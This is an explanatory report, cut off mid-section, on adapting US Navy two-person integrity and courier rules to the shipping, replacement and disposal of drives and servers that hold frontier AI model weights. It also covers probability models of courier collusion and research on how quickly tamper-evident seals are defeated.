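# Two-person chain of custody for storage media and hardware that hold AI model weights

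## What custody rules protect, and where model weights are stored

Two-person chain of custody is a method of moving and storing secret material in which no one is ever alone with the material and a written record accounts for everyone who has held it. Governments use it for the keys, devices and documents that protect their communications, known as communications security (COMSEC) material. The same method could protect the weights of frontier AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Weights are kept in guarded data centers most of the time, but the drives and servers that hold them are moved in and out. Companies ship this equipment between sites, replace it when it fails and scrap it when it ages. Few published rules cover these movements, so a company that wants two-person custody has to adapt rules that governments wrote for keys.

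### Custody, two-person integrity and dual control

The term "chain of custody" is most familiar from criminal evidence, and the *chain of custody* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still defines it as a process that documents who handled the evidence, when it changed hands and why. *Chain of Custody and Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2023), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), extends the idea to equipment, systems and data. It defines a break in the chain as a period when control of the item is uncertain and nobody can account for what happened to it. After a break, the owner can no longer rule out harm, though the break doesn't prove that any occurred. For some breaks, CISA advises replacing the equipment outright.

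A courier who opens the box can leave that out of the record. The usual safeguard is two-person integrity (TPI), which the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) sets out in detail. At least two authorized people must be present whenever the material is accessible, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does it wrongly. While handling the material, they must keep it and each other in constant view. They store it behind a lock with two combinations. No manager may know both combinations, and no one person may change both. Any lapse is a reportable incident.

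The competence requirement is easy to overlook. Two people do not satisfy the rule if one of them is a guard who cannot tell a proper key transfer from an improper one.

The Navy applies TPI narrowly, which suggests that the rule is burdensome. It covers top-secret keys and the devices that hold them unencrypted. Keys marked secret or below do not need it unless a local commander requires it, and tactical units in the field are exempt. The Navy also waives TPI for equipment from which nobody can extract the key. An ordinary drive holding unencrypted weights would not qualify for that waiver, because drives are designed to let users read the data on them.

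Dual control differs from TPI, though the two often appear together. Under dual control, an act cannot happen unless two people take part. NIST's catalogue of security controls calls this dual authorization, and its text, as reproduced on G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* page, requires two authorized people to approve a privileged command before it runs. Two engineers in different cities could do that without either seeing a drive. The Navy's safe uses both rules. Its double lock puts the door under dual control, and TPI governs what happens inside once the door is open.

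Official definitions of dual authorization and two-person integrity (TPI) overlap. NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* requires the "presence and actions" of two people, which is almost identical to the Navy's definition of TPI. Below, dual control and dual authorization mean that two people must act, and TPI means that two people must be present. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft standard for protecting frontier models, also lists them separately. It calls for dual authorization for critical operations on protected models, and for TPI during unescorted entry to rooms where protected information may be present. A company needs both, because dual control over a "copy" command does not stop a technician from pulling the drive out of its slot, and two people watching the slot will not see a remote export.

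Plain escorting is weaker than either. An escort is one authorized person who watches someone without authorization, such as a vendor's repair technician. No one observes the escort, and the technician usually does not know what the escort is allowed to do. Applied strictly, TPI would put two qualified employees in the room with the technician.

None of this stops two people who have agreed to steal something together. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that a would-be thief cannot count on a particular partner.

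### Why a copy is as good as the original

Model weights are a list of numbers, so anyone with an exact copy can run the same model. The research organization RAND (2024) explained why this makes weights the natural target for thieves. Training a frontier model takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing, with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can skip the training. Running the model takes only modest computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

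The theft of model weights can't be reversed, which is the main difference between weights and cryptographic keys. The Navy replaces keys on a schedule, generally destroys issued ones within 12 hours of the end of their use, and can replace a key early if it suspects a compromise. A stolen key may still expose old messages, but it can't decrypt new ones once it has been replaced. Stolen weights keep working even if the owner trains a better model. That argues for putting more effort into preventing theft than the key rules do, and relying less on detecting it afterwards.

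Weights suit physical custody because they are a distinct object stored in specific places. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the techniques behind a model, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and which someone can pass on in a short conversation.

### How large the weights are

The storage a model needs is the number of its parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. For one trillion parameters:

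1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

The weights of some models this size are public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported one from the French company Mistral in October 2026. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 2 TB.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful check because its file size is known. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 TB at two bytes each, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the download as 1.56 TB. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company stores the weights in a 4-bit format, which takes half a byte per parameter, so the file can be smaller than that of a model with fewer parameters stored at higher precision. At that size the weights take 1.4 TB, and the scaling factors that the format needs, plus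 some parts probably kept at higher precision, would account for the rest.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. One meant for resuming training is larger than the weights alone because it also holds the optimizer's running averages and often a more precise copy of every parameter. In a common training set-up, it takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a trillion-parameter model.

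All of these fit on one drive. In May 2026 the memory maker Micron announced that it was shipping a 245 TB solid-state drive for data centers (*Redefining rack-scale density with breakthrough energy efficiency versus hard drives*, 2026). HotHardware pointed out that Kioxia had reached that capacity first, with a drive in the 2.5-inch format familiar from laptops. A 245 TB drive can hold 122 copies of a 2 TB model. Downing (2026), in *Enterprise SSD roadmaps examined*, found 512 TB drives planned for 2027.

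RAND treated the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since terabytes are harder to copy unnoticed. That is a fair point over a network, where 2 TB takes almost four and a half hours to cross a one-gigabit link and a defender can cap the rate or raise an alarm. Size offers little protection once someone has physical possession of a drive. If anything, a good network defense makes taking the drive more attractive than copying the weights over the network.

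### Where weights rest

Weights are stored in other places besides the official master copy. The table lists the main ones. It leaves out encryption, which affects what a thief can read from a drive but not whether the drive retains data.

| Place | Why weights are there | Without power | Can it leave the building with data on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central storage | Master copies and checkpoints | Data remain | Yes, though one drive may hold only fragments of a model |
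| Drives inside servers | Local copies for faster loading | Data remain | Yes, possibly a whole model |
| Backups | Recovery after a failure | Data remain | Yes, and some backups exist to be kept off site |
| Portable transfer drives | Moves between sites | Data remain | Yes, by design |
| Workstations and laptops | Researchers' convenience | Data remain | Yes, very easily |
| Server main memory | Staging on the way to the accelerators | Data vanish | Not in ordinary handling |
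| Accelerator memory | Computation | Data vanish | Not in ordinary handling |

Drives inside servers are the easiest to forget, because people think of servers as machines for computing, not storage. One of the launch commands Moonshot AI publishes for Kimi K3 connects the serving software to a model cache folder on the machine's own disk, and anything in that folder remains after the software stops. A company with a closed model may well load its weights differently, but unless it has checked, it should assume that any server that has run a model still holds a copy.

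Model weights should not be stored on laptops. RAND recommends storing weights only on servers, starting at the second of its five security levels, and lists extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers get around a strong main defense. Custody rules for data-center drives don't cover unlisted copies. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, said that some developers still kept weights on laptops and researchers' own hardware, but expected this to become rarer.

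Thiergart and colleagues point out that accelerators, the chips that train and run models, hold unencrypted data in memory during computation, and they want that memory physically protected against tampering. The memory loses its contents within seconds of being unplugged, or somewhat more slowly if someone chills the chips, so an accelerator on a loading dock does not contain a model. Its circuit board does have small chips that keep their contents without power, which store firmware, the built-in software that starts the device. These chips are far too small to hold the weights, but they can hold malicious code.

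### What can go wrong

The simplest harm is loss, where a drive is missing and nobody knows why. The company can probably still run its model from another copy, but it cannot tell whether the drive fell behind a rack or someone sold it, so it has to plan for the worse case. Theft looks the same to the company, at least at first.

Secret copying is worse than either, because nothing goes missing. Someone can copy the drive, put it back and send it on. At 7 gigabytes per second, a realistic speed for a data-center drive, copying 2 TB takes under five minutes if the receiving device keeps up, so a custody gap of a few minutes is long enough. On arrival, the recipient usually compares a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) with the sender's value, but the hashes will match because copying doesn't change the data.

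Substitution means swapping the item for another one in transit. A thief may leave a similar drive behind to delay discovery. A more ambitious attacker may deliver altered weights so that the recipient runs a modified model. Checking the hash helps here, as long as the recipient got the sender's hash by a route the attacker did not control.

The last harm occurs when an attacker plants a hostile component, which may be a modified circuit board, altered firmware, or an extra device that looks like an ordinary part. RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a device. The attacker does not need to touch any weights during the shipment, because the component can act after the server is installed and the weights are loaded onto it.

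Loss, theft and secret copying threaten confidentiality, because outsiders might read the weights. Substitution and planted components threaten integrity, because the weights or the machines are no longer what the owner believes they are. A planted component can also break confidentiality. Thiergart and colleagues add availability, the ability to use the weights when needed, but spare copies protect it better than couriers can.

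The division matters because rules written to protect secrets can fail to protect integrity. A new server on its way from the factory contains nothing secret. The Navy does not require TPI in rooms used only to store equipment with no keys loaded, although it still restricts access to that equipment. An AI company that copied the TPI rule exactly would have no second person watching its new servers when planting something in them may be easiest.

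### How much protection: SL1 to SL5

How strict custody rules need to be depends on the attacker, and RAND's five security levels are the common scale. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unachievable. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an Institute for Security and Technology page from the project behind the draft standard, states that current best practice at frontier AI organizations falls short of SL5.

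Two-person rules start to become worthwhile at SL3, where the threat includes trusted employees. RAND's measures at that level include requiring several people to approve sensitive operations, and by SL5 they include supervised access for everyone. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others found so small a number unnecessary or unworkable.

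### Three movements

Drives and servers enter or leave a data center mainly during shipping between sites, replacement after a fault, and decommissioning, and each carries different risks. A drive shipped between sites may carry a complete model through places the owner does not control. The draft SL5 standard would make such shipments routine by requiring encrypted physical media for transfers too large for its deliberately low-bandwidth network links. Replacement after a fault brings in an untested part and sends out a failed one, which may be too damaged to erase but still readable in a laboratory. Decommissioning sends out whole racks, usually to a contractor and often years after anyone last considered what was stored on them.

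## Two couriers: who may carry the material and when one is enough

Once a drive leaves a guarded building, its safety depends largely on whoever is carrying it. US rules generally require two couriers for top-secret cryptographic keys, unless a government courier service carries them, but allow one courier for a top-secret document. No rule sets the number for model weights, so a company has to decide whether its drives are more like the keys or the document.

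The most detailed courier rules cited here come from EKMS-1E, the 2017 U.S. Navy manual that also defines two-person integrity (TPI). It is probably no longer current. In *Communications Security*, Headquarters Marine Corps reminds the units whose keys it manages to carry out their 2026 self-assessments under a manual called CMS 1A, and on another page it cites the CMS 1A series as its source for handling procedures. EKMS-1E applied to both the Navy and the Marine Corps, so CMS 1A has presumably replaced it for both. A company can still borrow the design of the 2017 rules, but it should not claim to follow current Navy practice.

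### The two-person test in transit

TPI depends on constant view and competence. The U.S. Navy ties competence to "the task being performed", so someone can qualify to carry a sealed package, which is easier than opening it, without being qualified to open it.

The unit's key manager or an alternate must collect a package together with a second person. If the package stays sealed, the second person needs only authorization for the trip and a clearance for the most highly classified material the unit may hold. To open the package, inspect the contents and sign for them, the second person also needs written authorization for access to keys, and sometimes a further clearance for intelligence material. The two people who sign are responsible for maintaining two-person integrity (TPI) until they have locked the material in a two-combination safe.

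For model weights, the second courier would need to know the planned route, what an intact seal looks like, and that nobody may take the case into a back room, but not how a storage array works. The second person at the receiving bench should know enough about drives to notice an extra cable.

The Navy also accepts some substitutes for a second person. To protect keyed equipment in a fixed place, a unit can use a cage or a door with two approved locks, or a camera feed that someone can watch constantly. When moving equipment, one aircrew member may carry loaded key devices as far as the flight line if the devices are in a box with TPI-approved combination locks. The second lock replaces the second person because the carrier should not be able to open the box alone.

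That tradeoff makes more sense for keys than for unencrypted weights. The Navy can replace the keys if the crew member disappears with the box, but a thief with a box of weights could take as long as necessary to break in.

### Who may carry what

The U.S. Navy decides who may carry a key based on its classification. These rules apply when keys move between accounts, which are the units or offices that formally hold them.

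| Classification of the key | Defense or State Department couriers | The unit's own cleared couriers | Registered mail or cleared ground carrier | Ordinary commercial carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Yes, without TPI | Yes, with TPI | No | No |
| Secret | Yes | Yes, and one is normally enough | No | No |
| Confidential | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unclassified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with conditions |

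The same carriers may transport Top Secret and Secret keys, and the main additional requirement for Top Secret keys in transit is a second person. At the lower levels, registered mail must not pass through a foreign postal system, and the cleared ground carriers operate only within the continental United States. An ordinary carrier may transport unclassified keys only within US territory, and it must be a US company that tracks the package continuously and gets a signature on delivery.

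Cryptographic equipment with no keys in it has looser rules. A commercial carrier may carry it within the United States if the carrier can say within 24 hours where a lost package was last seen, uses a security cage during long stops, and keeps a continuous record of custody. The nearest equivalent for AI hardware is a new server that has never held weights, though these rules would do little to stop someone from planting a component in it.

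Equipment with secret material built into it must travel the same way as keys. By analogy, a used server with its drives still inside is a shipment of weights, regardless of how it is labeled on the freight paperwork. The company can either remove the drives first or send the whole machine under the stricter rules.

### Why the courier services are exempt

Top-secret keys do not need TPI while they are with the Defense Courier Division or the State Department's couriers. The U.S. Navy gives no reason for this exemption, but it probably depends on which organization carries the keys. Sealed packaging cannot fully explain it, because a unit's own couriers also carry sealed packages and still need a second person.

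With a courier service, the person carrying a package does not know what is in it. A unit's own courier may be the key manager, who knows what the package contains and when it will leave, and who may have access to the equipment that uses its contents. A service courier works for neither the sender nor the recipient, and knows that everything the service carries is sensitive but cannot tell from the outer wrapper which package is worth stealing. A thief who recruited one service courier could not be sure that the courier would ever carry the right package.

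The Navy also limits how much a single package can hold. For keys that it replaces at least quarterly, a package normally contains no more than four editions, or successive sets of the key. Larger quantities enter the defense courier system in staggered shipments that are unlikely to end up together, so one dishonest courier can steal only a limited run of keys. A courier who steals a drive holding a complete model gets the whole model, but a company could limit the loss by splitting the model across several shipments.

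Special containers may also provide some of the protection that a second courier would. An older Defense Department rule, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, mentions specialized shipping containers for defense couriers. State Department couriers also have legal protection under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which bars foreign states from opening a diplomatic bag or arresting the courier. This protects the package from outsiders but not from a dishonest courier.

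The exemption ends at the pickup counter, where two people must collect the package if the receiving account is allowed to hold top-secret keys. This applies whatever the package contains, which is sensible because nobody can be sure of the contents until someone opens it. An AI company could likewise send two people to collect every sealed package that arrives at a site approved for weights.

The company could not normally use the exemption. The defense courier service accepts classified communications-security, cryptologic and imagery material, plus a few unclassified cryptographic items, and a private company's weights are not on that list. A parcel firm is not a fair substitute either. The company could set up its own transport team, in which the sender would not choose the couriers and the couriers would not know which case holds the weights. Until it has a team like that, its couriers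 are closer to the Navy unit's own people, who need a second person.

### What a courier has to do

Most of the U.S. Navy's rules for couriers would apply to a lone courier as well as a pair. Couriers must carry written authorization, either official travel orders or a courier card, throughout the trip. They also need written instructions for protecting the material and for handling emergencies, including its loss. The recipient gets the itinerary and expected arrival time in advance, so someone can act if the courier doesn't arrive. On trips abroad, the courier carries the telephone number of the nearest U.S. embassy or consulate for every country on the flight path.

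Keys must stay in the courier's constant personal custody. Bulkier equipment can go in a locked compartment, loaded last and unloaded first, and the courier must not leave it on a loading dock or in a baggage area. A drive that holds a whole model can be small enough to carry by hand, so personal custody is practical for weights, though not for a rack of servers.

Couriers may take material on a commercial flight only if a commanding officer approves the flight as operationally necessary, and they may carry only what is immediately needed. The Navy prefers direct flights. It strongly discourages using foreign airlines for travel outside the United States, because of terrorism and the lack of US control. A higher headquarters must approve any use of a foreign airline, after seeing the airline, stops and times.

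Only authorized officials may inspect the package, and only with the courier present. They may look at the outside and X-ray the package. The Code of Federal Regulations has similar instructions for companies that do classified work for the US government. If a screener asks an employee to open a classified package, the employee must explain that it is classified and cannot be opened. Only customs or other government officials can insist on opening it. The employee also carries a letter with a description of the material and a request that it stay closed.

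An AI company can write such a letter, but its drives are not classified, so an airport screener would have no particular reason to honor it. The company should decide beforehand whether its couriers will open the case or abandon the trip, because two tired people at a checkpoint are poorly placed to make that decision.

Overnight stops are harder because the courier has to sleep. Under the federal rule, contractors must arrange storage before departure, at a government site or a cleared contractor's facility, if the trip will need it. The Interior Business Center's *Instructions to Courier/Escort* has couriers at the US Interior Department pledge never to leave the material unattended. On overnight stops, they store it at a military facility, an embassy or a cleared contractor's site, and get a signed receipt from the person who accepts responsibility for it.

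The U.S. Navy is more lenient during unexpected events, such as travel delays. If no authorized storage is available, couriers may keep the material with them overnight, even in a hotel. They must stay in government quarters on a base if they can, keep continuous control of the material, and try to reach their security officer for guidance.

For unencrypted weights, a night in a hotel is a serious weakness. A thief needs only minutes with the drive, and two people cannot both keep watch all night and travel safely the next day. Keeping two people awake at all times would take three couriers, each sleeping for a different eight hours. It would usually be cheaper to plan a route without an overnight stop and arrange secure storage along the way in case of delay.

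Navy couriers need not carry weapons unless the official who appoints them thinks local conditions make it advisable. The second courier is there mainly to watch the first, since two unarmed people offer little defense against robbers.

### When one courier is enough

Ordinary top-secret documents can travel with one person. Under the industrial security rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor needs written permission from its government customer to send top-secret material outside its premises. It may then use a cleared employee as the courier. The courier gets a briefing and a photo identity card, and carries an inventory of the material. For the permitted methods, Part 117 relies on another section of the Code, *§ 2001.46 Transmission*, which lists "a designated courier or escort with Top Secret clearance". Neither text generally requires a second courier.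 If a shipment needs escorts, the contractor must send enough of them to keep it under continuous surveillance, which might mean one person for a briefcase and several for a truck.

Under the same section on transmission, an agency head may approve a special container in place of a courier on a direct flight. The container must be built to show signs of any forced entry, and it must have an approved combination padlock and an electronic seal that would reveal a secret opening. The airline must protect the container until delivery.

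Other governments also use single couriers for secret documents. Australia's government-wide Protective Security Policy Framework has long used the term "safe hand" for carriage by an authorized officer, or by a succession of officers each responsible for the item in turn. The definition does not require two officers to travel together. Australia has separate instructions for cryptographic material, so safe hand is best compared with the US rule for documents.

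A top-secret key needs two couriers while a top-secret document needs only one, most likely because a stolen key would expose more. A stolen document reveals what is written in it, but a stolen key can reveal every message encrypted with it, and its users may keep sending messages because they don't know about the theft. The rules in Part 117 may also show what the government thinks a second person is for. One employee may carry top-secret material, but two authorized people must destroy it, perhaps because a recipient can confirm that a document arrived, while nobody can check afterward that the right document was destroyed.

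This reasoning does not fit weights well, because the recipient can confirm that a drive arrived but must rely on the seals to tell whether anyone copied it on the way. If the drive is readable, two people should therefore carry it, as with top-secret keys.

One courier could be enough for an encrypted drive if that courier has no access to the key. The U.S. Navy similarly has its units mark and handle disks of encrypted keys as Secret, a level that does not normally need two-person integrity (TPI). With only one courier, the company would be relying on the encryption to protect the weights from that person. For its most valuable models, it might reasonably want a second courier as well, since a mistake in the encryption would otherwise leave one person alone with readable weights.

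### How much the second person adds

A simple probability model shows what the second courier is worth. Suppose that each courier is corrupt with probability *p*. If the two are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is *p* × *p*. But couriers who work together may have the same friends or grievances, or the same foreign intelligence service may have approached them both. The correlation *r* measures how far corruption in one goes with corruption in the other, from 0 for no connection to 1 for couriers who are always both honest or both corrupt. The chance that both are corrupt is then:

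P(both corrupt) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term is the covariance, the extra probability that comes from the link between them. For *p* = 1% and *r* = 0.1, the total is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00109, or about 0.11%. These values are only illustrations, since there is no good way to measure *p* or *r* for a particular company.

| Correlation *r*, with *p* = 1% | Chance that both are corrupt | Reduction in risk compared with one courier |
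|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 50 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2 times |
| 1 | 1% | None |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit of a second courier. With *r* = 0.1, if one courier is corrupt, the chance that the other is also corrupt is almost 11%, rather than 1%. The second courier then reduces the risk by a factor of nine, instead of the factor of 100 that independence would give.

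Better background checks cannot restore the full benefit of a second courier. Cutting *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance that both couriers are corrupt to about 0.01%, a worthwhile gain, but the pair is still only about ten times safer than one courier. However low *p* goes, the second person cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of 1/*r*. A company that already vets its staff carefully should therefore put some effort into choosing couriers with little connection to each other.

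### Choosing the pair

The U.S. Navy's courier pairs may not be very independent. When a unit moves its own top-secret keys, it usually pairs the key manager or an alternate with another cleared member of the same organization. The two have the same commander and may see each other every day. Both know the procedures, so they are good at spotting mistakes, but their familiarity can also lead them to trust each other too much.

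An AI company could improve on the Navy's rules by choosing the second courier from a different reporting line, or by having the sending site choose one courier and the receiving site the other. Different people should make the two choices, or a single corrupt manager could assign both conspirators. However, a courier from an unrelated department may not recognize a wrong procedure, and would need training first.

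Rotating partners, the other common remedy, can make it more likely that two couriers who are already conspiring will travel together at least once. Suppose a company has 20 couriers, two of whom are conspiring. If it divides them at random into ten permanent pairs, the chance that the conspirators become partners is 1 in 19, or about 5%. If it draws a new pair at random for every trip, the chance is only 1 in 190 each time, but the chance that they travel together at least once in 100 trips is 41%.

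Under both systems, two conspirators make about half a trip together in every 100, on average. Permanent pairs concentrate the risk in the unlucky case where the two are assigned to each other, while rotation spreads it out. Spreading it out is attractive for keys, because a pair with one opportunity gets only a few editions, but for weights one opportunity is enough. Random rotation can therefore make things worse when the people are already conspiring.

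Rotating the pairs is most useful against conspiracies that have not formed yet. A courier who works with the same partner for years has time to learn that partner's debts and complaints, and to raise the subject of theft gradually. Rotation interrupts this, and it also makes planning harder if couriers learn who their partner is only shortly before departure.

A company can keep much of that benefit by rotating couriers within two lists, drawn from different departments or sites, and taking one person from each. Two friends on the same list would then never travel together. The company should also limit the number of trips, because each new pairing could bring together two people willing to collude.

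### What the model leaves out

The formula overstates the risk of collusion in one respect, because it counts every pair in which both couriers are corrupt, including pairs that don't work together. If neither courier knows the other is corrupt, each may behave well because the other is watching.

It also assumes that an honest courier always notices what a corrupt one does, which is too optimistic. People look at their phones, fall asleep in cars and go to the bathroom. These lapses matter because sending two people roughly doubles the chance that at least one is corrupt. With *p* = 1% and *r* = 0.1, about 1.8% of pairs contain exactly one corrupt courier. If the honest partner misses the theft one time in ten, that adds 0.18 percentage points to the risk, more than the 0.11 points from collusion.

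Two couriers are worse than one if honest partners miss more than half of the thefts. This threshold doesn't depend on *p* or *r*, as long as some pairs contain one honest and one corrupt courier and a corrupt courier traveling alone would always succeed. The competence and constant-view requirements therefore make the second courier worth sending, and a second courier who doesn't meet them may add more risk than protection.

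Coercion does not fit the model well either. An honest courier may give in when someone threatens a family member, and a background check from the year before would not have predicted it. Criminals who can threaten one courier can often threaten both, particularly if they know the names and the route, so the correlation may be close to 1 when it matters most. Limiting the itinerary to people who need it would help, as would giving each courier a way to raise an alarm without the other's knowledge.

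The couriers' honesty hardly matters in a robbery. A second courier can call for help or give a better description of the attackers, and the recipient, who has the itinerary in advance, will notice if nobody arrives. But these measures don't recover the drive, so the company then depends on whatever stops the robbers from reading it.

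## Packaging, tamper-evident seals and inspection on arrival

Couriers get tired, and two of them can collude, so the recipient needs a way to check what happened on the journey without relying on their word. An opaque wrapper hides the fact that a package is worth opening, and a seal should leave a mark if someone opens it anyway. Wrapping is simple to get right, but seals are weaker than they look, and better inspection usually helps more than buying more expensive seals.

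### Two wrappers

The U.S. Navy ships keys and classified communications-security items in two layers of opaque wrapping, securely sealed. The inner wrapper shows the classification, the sender's and recipient's account numbers, a package number, any special handling marks and an instruction that only the account manager may open it. The outer wrapper shows the sender's and recipient's addresses and whatever else the carrier needs for delivery. Nothing on it may suggest that the package contains keys, classified material or cryptographic equipment.

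A plain outer wrapper keeps carriers from identifying packages worth stealing. A mailroom clerk who opens it by mistake sees the warning on the inner wrapper before any secrets. The outer wrapper also takes the ordinary shipping scuffs, so damage to the inner one is more suspicious. The Navy treats a damaged inner wrapper on keys or classified equipment as a reportable incident.

Senders must also remove the markings that show when a key takes effect and expires. An AI company could likewise remove model names and release dates, and keep its logo off the case. The delivery address is harder to disguise, and that of a well-known data center gives a fair idea of what is inside.

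The Navy's lighter requirements for a second escort also depend on the wrapping staying intact. Sealed packaging replaces the second person altogether in one case, the written copies of safe combinations that units keep for emergencies. Each copy is wrapped in foil inside a sealed envelope. The envelopes are exempt from two-person integrity (TPI) and may share a container with a single lock, even though two of them together could open a two-person safe. Apart from the packaging and the lock, the protection is an inspection at least once a month.

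A company that relaxes a two-person rule because a package is sealed is therefore betting that someone will notice a broken seal.

### A seal is a procedure

A seal only leaves evidence of tampering for someone to find later, as Johnston (2006) explained in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*. It doesn't delay intruders as a lock does, or summon help during a break-in as an alarm does. Roger Johnston, a physicist, led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested seals for many years, and later continued the work at Argonne National Laboratory.

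Because a seal depends on someone finding the evidence, its quality as an object is only part of the matter. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, argued that a seal's effectiveness depends critically on its "use protocol", which covers everything from buying the seals to training the inspectors. For a case of drives, a reasonable protocol would have five steps:

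1. The company buys seals with unique serial numbers, locks up the unused ones and counts them regularly. Anyone who can take a blank seal has a genuine replacement.
2. Two people check the contents, close the case, apply the seal, photograph it and record its number. Operators of some high-value keys put the bag number in a script that witnesses sign.
3. The sender gives the number and photograph to the recipient by a route that the couriers do not control.
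4. On arrival, two inspectors compare the seal with the number and photograph before anyone opens the case.
5. If anything differs, they stop and follow a written rule that leaves them no discretion to carry on.

The U.S. Navy has a similar routine for arrivals. Two people open every shipment of keys, and one of them must be the account manager or an alternate. They inspect both wrappers, open the package and compare the contents with the transfer form. They then examine the protective packaging around the keys themselves, following the guidance for that type of packaging. They may not open this protective packaging just to count what is inside.

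To keep that packaging easy to inspect, the Navy also forbids stick-on labels on it and permanent ink on key canisters. The National Security Agency (NSA) puts its own barcode labels on the canisters, so the manager peels these off and looks for damage underneath. A company's asset tags and shipping labels could also hide signs of tampering on a drive case, so they should go well away from the seal and the seams.

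Tracking labels help a company find the right box, but they are no substitute for a seal. Johnston warned that bar codes and radio tags are rarely much use for detecting tampering.

"Sealed" also does not always mean tamper-evident. Under the Navy's rules, loose pieces of key can count as resealed once someone puts them in a zip-lock bag, which is meant to prevent loss or misuse and would not show that someone had opened it. A company policy that requires drives to travel "sealed" should name the type of seal.

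### Evident, resistant and responding

A tamper-evident package shows if someone has opened it, while a tamper-resistant one is hard to open. A tamper-responding device detects an intrusion and responds, usually by erasing the keys inside. Vendors often blur these terms. Johnston objected to calling seals tamper-resistant, since resistance is what locks are for. He added that a seal nobody could tamper with could not record tampering. Barrier seals, common on cargo containers, combine a lock and a seal in one device. He considered them a compromise that is neither the best lock nor the best seal for the job.

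FIPS 140-3, NIST's standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys, uses all three ideas. At Level 2, the device must show evidence of tampering. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure or a hard coating, and if the enclosure has doors or removable covers, opening one must immediately erase any unprotected keys. At Level 4, tamper detection must completely surround the device, so that breaking in from any direction erases the keys, even without external power. The device must also protect itself when the voltage or temperature leaves its normal range.

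A tamper-responding enclosure has a large advantage over a seal in transit because it works even if nobody inspects it. But it protects only what it can erase quickly, and overwriting terabytes of weights takes far longer than destroying a short key, which is almost instant. It therefore makes sense to encrypt the drive, protect the key with the enclosure, and send the key separately from the drive.

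Such devices can also raise false alarms. The Navy tells senders to remove the batteries from most equipment before shipping, but to leave them in certain newer devices. Without batteries, these would arrive in a tampered state and have to be reported as an incident and returned to the vendor. An AI company using similar devices would need to keep a second copy of the key somewhere safe. A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers only the key device, not the server or case around it.

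### How quickly seals fail

In an early study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia examined 94 seals, most of them widely used, and learned to defeat them all. They wrote that computer storage media are often highly vulnerable to physical tampering. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco later assessed many more seals, and more thoroughly, in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002).

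*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gives the fullest results, from a close study of 244 seals ranging from simple mechanical ones to electronic ones. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. Johnston's team counted a seal as defeated only if someone could remove it and then reseal the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing, so cutting a seal off did not count. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each seal by one well-practiced person using low-tech methods.

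| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of repeating it on another seal of the same type | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

Expensive seals were barely harder to defeat than cheap ones. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation in that time. Each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds.

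The 43-second figure excludes practice, which often took much longer than devising the attack. It applies only if the attacker can reach the seal unobserved, which two attentive couriers would prevent. The evidence that inspectors would have been fooled is also uneven. The team developed 393 attacks and tested 7% of them in blind or double-blind trials with the people who used or inspected the seals. For another 34%, it had no users to test against and relied on its own judgment. For most of the rest, it relied on informal tests, or on users who agreed that the attack would work after seeing a demonstration or hearing a briefing.

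The seals are also at least 20 years old. Some current products may be better, but the vendor should have to prove it, especially since a higher price was such a poor guide to quality.

In a small test at a conference on security seals, Johnston and colleagues asked 72 tamper-detection experts to pick out the food and drug packages that an undergraduate had quickly tampered with. The experts did no better than random guessing. This result is more relevant than a defeat time to how often a company's own inspectors would miss an opened package. Consumer packaging is a weak form of seal, so the result may not carry over to a good seal on a drive case. Still, it is a reason not to assume that experienced people will notice tampering.

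### New Jersey's voting machines

Seals can work better in practice than laboratory tests suggest, if users follow careful procedures. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, studied how New Jersey used seals on its voting machines and found that the state did not follow such procedures. He wrote about it on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

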